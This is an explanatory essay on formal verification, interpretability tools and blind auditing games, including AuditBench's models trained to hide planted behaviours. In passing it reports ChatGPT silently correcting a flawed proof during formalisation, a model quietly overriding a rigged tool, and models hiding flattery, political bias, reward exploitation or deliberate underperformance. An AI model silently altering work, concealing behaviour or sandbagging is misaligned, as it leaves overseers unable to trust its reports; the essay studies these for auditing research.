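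A certificate for the theorem also doesn't cover the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1\geq 0$ whenever $x\geq -1$. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at $x=0$. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one estimate in the paper is stronger than its Lean counterpart. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. But someone who reads it to learn why the theorem holds, or to reuse a step, can't rely on the certificate to show that the written argument is correct.

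In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. That is a reasonable description of knowledge, but Lean is an unusually good authority, because anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check or write another kernel. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis with Anthropic's models takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

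### Code that AI writes

AI now writes much ordinary software, and people check it less rigorously. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure measures people's involvement, not whether they understood the code. A programmer who tells an AI agent to try another approach has steered it, even if they couldn't explain the resulting code.

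Take a function that is supposed to sort a list of numbers. A tester can run it on a thousand lists, with the usual limits of sampling. A reviewer can read the code, which is fine as long as they can follow it. Or someone can write a formal specification with two conditions:

1. The numbers in the output never decrease.
2. The output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

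An AI can then try to prove in Lean that the function meets both conditions for every possible list. If it succeeds, the user doesn't have to understand the code, however strange it is, but does have to understand the conditions. If the author forgets the second condition, a function that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list is never out of order. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the danger that a formal statement differs from what its author meant, and they treat it as a human responsibility.

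Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the timing of simultaneous processes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree that the bugs were real. But they argue that a run in which the AI does everything doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only the formal model of the code and the specification that went into it. If the AI leaves network failures out of its model, it may prove that the program never loses a message, even though users will still lose messages when the network fails. In their view, now that proofs take little effort to produce, the main difficulty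 is choosing the specification and the assumptions.

### Bounds on a neural network's outputs

A trained network is a program too, and for small networks a verifier can prove that the output stays within limits for a whole range of inputs. Here is one with a single input $x$ and two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from 1 to 2, and the specification requires $y$ to stay above 0. Then $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds don't prove the specification, because they allow $y$ to be exactly 0.

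The bound is loose because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which occurs at $x=1$, with the highest $h_2$, which occurs at $x=2$. The verifier can improve it by splitting the range. Between 1 and 1.5, $h_1$ is at least 1 and $h_2$ is at most 0.5, so $y$ is at least 0.5. Between 1.5 and 2, $h_1$ is at least 2 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at least 1. Together, these two calculations prove that $y$ is at least 0.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs between 1 and 2. A more sophisticated verifier might get the exact answer without splitting the range, because neither neuron is cut off at zero there and so $y=(2x-1)-(x-1)=x$. Neither method requires anyone to know what the neurons are for.

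Larger networks are much harder to verify. Each neuron that may or may not be cut off at zero can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about a quadrillion. Good verifiers avoid most of this splitting, and the developers of α,β-CROWN, one of the best known, say it scales to image-recognition networks with millions of weights, though large language models have hundreds of billions. The properties verified are also usually narrow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier work with automated provers mostly verified local robustness, for example that a network still recognises a particular photograph if every pixel changes slightly.

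### Why "honest" and "harmless" are hard to specify

Even a verifier that could handle a full-size language model would need a specification that a computer can evaluate, like $y>0$, and nobody has one for "harmless". The dose at which a common painkiller damages the liver is useful to both a worried parent and a poisoner. Whether the answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and the model's input and output may reveal neither. A developer could use a stand-in, such as a second model that scores answers for harmfulness, and try to prove that the scores stay low. But the proof would cover only the scores, so a harmful answer that the second model mistakenly scored low would still meet the specification.

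"Honest" is hard to specify for another reason. An honest speaker says what they believe, so the specification would have to identify the activations that make up the model's beliefs, if it has any. An auditor who could do that would already have solved much of interpretability. A specification that instead required true answers would need a formal account of all the facts a user might ask about, and it would count every innocent mistake as a lie.

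Translating mathematical prose faithfully into formal language requires resolving its ambiguities. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving them is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No computer program can solve even the halting problem in every case. Their result applies to a method that would work on all texts, and mathematicians still formalise particular theorems because they can agree on what a theorem means. People don't agree in the same way on what counts as harm, which seems to explain the difficulty better than the proof does.

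Narrower rules are easier to specify. A company might require that its AI agent never make a payment above £100 without a person's approval. It can enforce that rule in the payment software, and then it only has to verify a small piece of ordinary code rather than the agent's weights.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Some goals for a model do have a precise specification, accuracy on a well-defined task being the obvious one. Gross and colleagues used such a task to test whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The theorems had the form

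$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(l,\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t}))\right]\geq b$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ is a random input, $\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t})$ the model's output and $l$ the right answer. The score $f$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, so the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least $b$.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates $b$ from a model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does.

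The researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number in a list. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most. If 50 and 45 are both in the list, 50 gets nearly 500 times as much attention. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees.

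| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, cruder bounds | 34.9% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, nearly 17 million of them, and requires no understanding of how the model works. The cubic proof uses the model's structure to skip most of them. For example, the model must answer 40 on the input 12, 40, 7, 33 if it answers 40 on all the simpler lists that keep the 40 and the final 33 but use only one of the other two numbers. The sub-cubic proofs go further by treating all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assuming the worst case for them. This works only because the head gives small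 numbers so little attention.

"Unexplained dimensions" are the quantities that a proof must take from the weights because the explanation doesn't predict them. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions were shorter, so more understanding went with less computation. But the shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, because the explanation leaves out small parts of what the models compute. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely, though the relationship was only moderate.

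The proof that used no understanding of the model therefore gave the best guarantee in the table. Understanding the model cut the computation needed for a proof by a factor of millions. That is a convenience for a task with 17 million inputs, but nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so a guarantee over all inputs would need some such shortcut. Someone relying on the guarantee might still not need to understand the particular model, as long as they could check the general argument and run the program.

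The main obstacle was the same looseness as in the two-neuron example. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each simplification introduced a small error. Without an explanation of how the errors combine, the proof had to assume the worst possible combination, so the guarantee became worthless even though the real errors stayed small. The researchers suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

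Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn how symmetries combine, such as rotations of an icosahedron. Its fuller explanation of these networks yielded shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations had. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined a part of some well-studied arithmetic networks that researchers had previously described only by listing its outputs, without any compression.

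In all this work, people had to write the proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool trained automatically to break a model's activations at many layers into simpler features. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer. Layer $l$ can multiply the previous layer's bound, $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, by up to a factor $K^{l}$, and then adds an error of its own. With a factor of 2 at every layer, an error in the first layer could grow a thousandfold over the next ten. On small story-writing models, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual multilayer-perceptron layers, but the bounds for a whole model were too loose to guarantee anything.

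## Tools that read a model's internals, and tests of what they say

Nobody can yet prove much about a full-size language model, so anyone who wants to know what happens inside one usually has to read its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. People can't interpret the raw numbers, so researchers have built several tools that turn them into words. Some of these tools produce output that only a specialist can understand. Others produce English sentences that anyone can read, but these may be false even when they are fluent.

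### The logit lens

The last step in Karpathy's name generator turns the activations into a probability for each token. The logit lens takes that step early, on activations from partway through the computation:

$$p_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model normally applies last. Most large models also rescale the list before applying $W_U$. The lens works because each layer adds its results to a running list called the residual stream, so an unfinished list has the same format as a finished one. For "emma", someone could apply the lens after the attention step and before the multilayer perceptron. If "a" already ranked first at that point, attention was mostly responsible for the prediction.

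The lens's output is a ranking of tokens, which takes a specialist to interpret. If "Paris" tops the list halfway through a question about France, the model may have settled on its answer, or the activations may only reflect the topic. The lens can't show anything that doesn't fit into a single token, such as a suspicion about the user. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer technique to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including some that never appear in its output.

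### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into another form and then tries to rebuild the input from it. A sparse autoencoder does this with activations, using an encoder and a decoder:

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and there are usually far more features than numbers in $h$. In a common version, training minimises

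$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. Both solutions have zero error, but the second term is $7\lambda$ for the two-feature solution and $5\lambda$ for the one-feature solution. Training therefore favours descriptions with few active features, and researchers hope that each feature will match one concept.

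The features come without names. A specialist or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label, such as "chocolate in recipes". Everyone else reads this label, which is a guess based on a sample of examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the set of features can have unpredictable gaps, so a concept may matter to the model but have no feature.

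A steering vector is a way to test what a direction in the activations does. The researcher takes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, for example whether they mention that the model is undergoing a test, and subtracts the average activations:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{test}}-\bar h_{\text{no test}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

The researcher then adds $\alpha v$ to the activations while the model runs. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model act more as if it were in a test, and a negative $\alpha$ less. Anyone can read the resulting answers, but choosing the prompts, the layer and the size of $\alpha$ takes a specialist, because adding too large a multiple of $v$ makes the model incoherent.

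### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary English. The user writes a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after a few placeholder characters. Once the oracle has processed the placeholders through its second layer, the program adds the activations under study to the oracle's own:

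$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is an activation from the model under study, $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and the double bars stand for length. If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ has length 250, the formula shrinks $v_i$ to length 10 before adding it. The oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, whatever their length.

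An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about a million examples of three types: questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. The trainers knew the right answers because they had the text. Training took only ten hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights. But auditors want answers that nobody can look up, so they have to hope that the training carries over to their questions.

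Anyone can understand an oracle's answers, and so can another model, such as an AI agent conducting an audit. But Karvonen and colleagues compare the oracle itself to a black box because it doesn't show the mechanism behind its answers, so the user now has a second network that nobody understands.

An oracle may also answer a question correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations, which carry a lot of information about it, and answering from that text. Someone with the text but no access to the internals could do the same. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and then gave them prompts with only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". Reconstructing that prompt would not reveal Maria's favourite food. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, against about 5% for models without oracle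 training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore extracted some information from the internals, but most of their answers were wrong. It's unclear how well a perfect tool would have done, because the fine-tuned models had not learned these facts reliably.

The oracles rarely say they don't know, since their training didn't reward it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training but report that oracles still frequently make things up. Many answers are also too vague to be wrong. One simple remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly. In a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were correct, but only 19.4% of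 cases produced one. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement among twenty answers was the best measure of how much to trust a free-text answer. If the auditor can list the possible answers beforehand, having the oracle score each one works better. Checking for agreement wouldn't expose an oracle that made the same plausible guess from the text every time.

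An oracle's plain-English answers can also hide information that its internal scores reveal. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. Yet its internal score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. A specialist who looked at the scores would have had useful evidence that a lay reader relying on the answers would have missed.

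### Natural-language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, avoid this by using text as the middle stage of an autoencoder. They make two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Each round of training goes as follows:

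1. The model under study processes some text, and the program saves an activation $h$ from one layer.
2. The verbaliser writes a description $z$ of it.
3. The reconstructor converts $z$ into a list of numbers, $AR(z)$.
4. The program measures the squared distance between $AR(z)$ and $h$.
5. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce that distance, and the verbaliser's weights change to make descriptions with small distances more likely.

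The quantity that both copies learn to reduce is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathbb E$ means the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report success as

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

This "fraction of variance explained" is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what it would be from always guessing $\bar h$.

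The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Two networks rewarded for passing numbers to each other might well develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well with the altered versions, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

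The verbaliser produces a few short passages of English for each activation, which anyone can read. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 is completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentions a rabbit, before the model has written any of the next line. Nobody had asked about rabbits, so a leading question can't have produced the description. But each activation yields up to about 500 tokens of description, so running the tool on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Researchers often have another language model search or summarise the output.

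### Invented details

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for general readers, warns that the descriptions can be wrong. For the rabbit couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. A reader can catch that error by checking the prompt, but Anthropic points out that the same fault could affect statements about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check.

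Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions with the texts they came from. False claims were common and did not become rarer during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics such as names and quotations. For a passage about Korean history, for instance, the tool got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All these measurements concern claims about the input, and the researchers can only assume that claims about the model's reasoning follow the same pattern.

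Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for independent evidence before fully trusting them. In one case, it found strong evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

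In another case, the model had to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which looks a little like concealment. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and used that answer instead of the tool's. A second method, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to the answer, supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

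Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. For the couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This might only mean that the vector made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became more common, though the edit didn't name any number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce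 it through Anthropic's public service.

Claims about what a model believes, such as that it is being tested, are the hardest to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and the tool's descriptions changed in the expected direction. They take this as evidence that the tool detects unspoken awareness of testing, but not that it measures how strong that awareness is.

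### CHIVE

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour that nobody has planted. All four authors had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. They held that a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict when it will change. For example, if a model makes a coding mistake because of misleading parameter names, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake.

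They needed many behaviours with known answers, and built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
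4. **Verify.** Separate runs of a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only those with high scores.

In the paper's main example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than "max", then adds "min". So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this sort of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The original names, which suggest a range, had caused the error even though the script showed the arithmetic.

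In the prediction test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. An edit counted as mattering if the measured change was at least 50 points and as not mattering if it was 15 or less; the researchers dropped cases in between. The predictor first worked from the conversation alone. In other runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rated a random edit that mattered above a random edit that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

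| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's performance, and two made it considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help either.

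The predictors did use the tools, but the resulting gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention whether programs could generate text, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%. In another case, the user hadn't named a channel on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma had filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

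The descriptions usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never explicitly connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model check the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. The judge found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three claims (0.6%), or 1.2% when it read the descriptions for every token rather than only those the predictor had chosen. Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already tell from the conversation.

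Supporters often argue that these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases, including the Russian replies. They gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour in each case and asked for five possible causes. The cause that the original researchers had found with the autoencoder was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Asking a model about itself had no special advantage either. Models that the team trained to predict their own behaviour became much better at it, but a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well.

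The paper acknowledges several limits. Anyone who can prompt the model could try the edit themselves, so the test is a proxy for cases where no such check exists, which are where the tools would be most valuable. Failure on the test is a bad sign for those harder cases, but it doesn't prove the tools would fail there. The predictor was not allowed to steer the model or change its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. The highest achievable score is unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. All the behaviours tested had causes that an edit to the prompt could isolate, which may not be true of a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

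The paper also defines an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour. A tool could in principle describe a computation accurately without helping with this kind of prediction. But for an auditor who wants to know why a model made a particular mistake, the comparison favours studying the model from outside. CHIVE's investigations need only black-box access to the model under study, and each costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model.

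These tools do better in audits of models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because narrow training tends to leave an odd concept in the activations, such as a secret word, that has no source in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The activations also may not contain the causal relationship at all, and finding it may require studying the weights.

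### Whether single neurons are readable

The obvious place to start with the weights is the neuron, which here means a unit in a multilayer perceptron (the name generator has 64). Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate those concepts.

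In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Neurons that look incoherent have often started with one pattern and extended to related ones. One that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

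Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, which comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. In January, before Cammarata's defense of neurons, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders did. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, where patterns across many neurons were easier to understand than single neurons and more faithful to the network. This may be weak evidence against Cammarata's claim about modern models, since he attributes the mess in another early image network to flaws in its design.

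Work at Anthropic in November supported part of his case. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what it then contributes. A neuron multiplies its activation $a$ by a fixed list of weights $w$ and adds the result to the residual stream:

$$h'=h+a\,w$$

A neuron amounts to a steering vector that the context switches on. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, so the two uses are coherent. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

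The critics mostly object to what people infer from such results. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. He and Cammarata could both be right, because someone can know what each neuron does without knowing how thousands of them combine. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons concern related concepts.

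The number of neurons that matter at once also grows with the model. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any given token. When a model kept only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts it had selected for a token, its loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token, so a person would have far more to read, however clear each neuron was.

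An auditor may not need to read every neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same Anthropic researchers picked out relevant neurons, sometimes using a Claude agent to choose them. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now puts more of its effort into work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more.

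## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

The most direct way to find out whether a tool helps auditors is to give it to some of them and see whether they find more. Nobody knows everything there is to find in a real model, so researchers plant something. They call the exercise an auditing game, and it usually goes as follows:

1. The researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour, such as flattering its users.
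2. They train it further to keep quiet about the behaviour when asked.
3. An auditor who doesn't know what they planted investigates the model with a certain set of tools.
4. The researchers compare the auditor's report with the truth, then repeat the game with other tools.

If auditors succeed in 35% of games with chat alone and in 50% with a tool, the tool's uplift is 15 percentage points.

The auditors in the first games were people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams uncovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it. In another game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. But skilled auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again. In most recent games the auditor is therefore an AI agent, which can start afresh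 thousands of times. These games measure whether access and tools help a language model find planted behaviours, so they provide little evidence about whether a person has to understand what the tools find.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, published in February 2026, is a set of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. Each model is a version of the openly available language model Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are obvious in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise.

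Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 example conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many models readily confessed, so the researchers added one of two kinds of concealment training. The lighter kind trained the model on its own answers with the confessions edited out. The heavier kind also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

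The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could always chat with the model under study and give it instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 audits in total.

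Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator can prompt the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. User-turn sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion makes the model continue raw text that has no chat formatting. Each also came in a batch version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and the investigator received all the results. A fourth tool supplied 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that runs models through ready-made scenarios.

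The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering vector. One kind steered the model towards honesty, and the other towards the way it behaved when prefilling pushed it to confess. The overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues state are:

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and batch text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and batch user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
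| Chat and batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and the single-prompt version of any of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Most of the gain from the batch tools came from the models trained on documents. With batch text completion, the investigator succeeded with 86.6% of those under lighter concealment and 82.6% of those under heavier concealment. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 is likely to write more of them when it continues raw text, so the tool suits behaviours planted this way. It requires more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows, but no access to the model's internals.

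The average effect of the five white-box tools, compared with chat alone, depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour learned from | Concealment training | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Heavier | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Lighter | Less than 1 point |
| Demonstrations | Heavier | 3.8 points worse |

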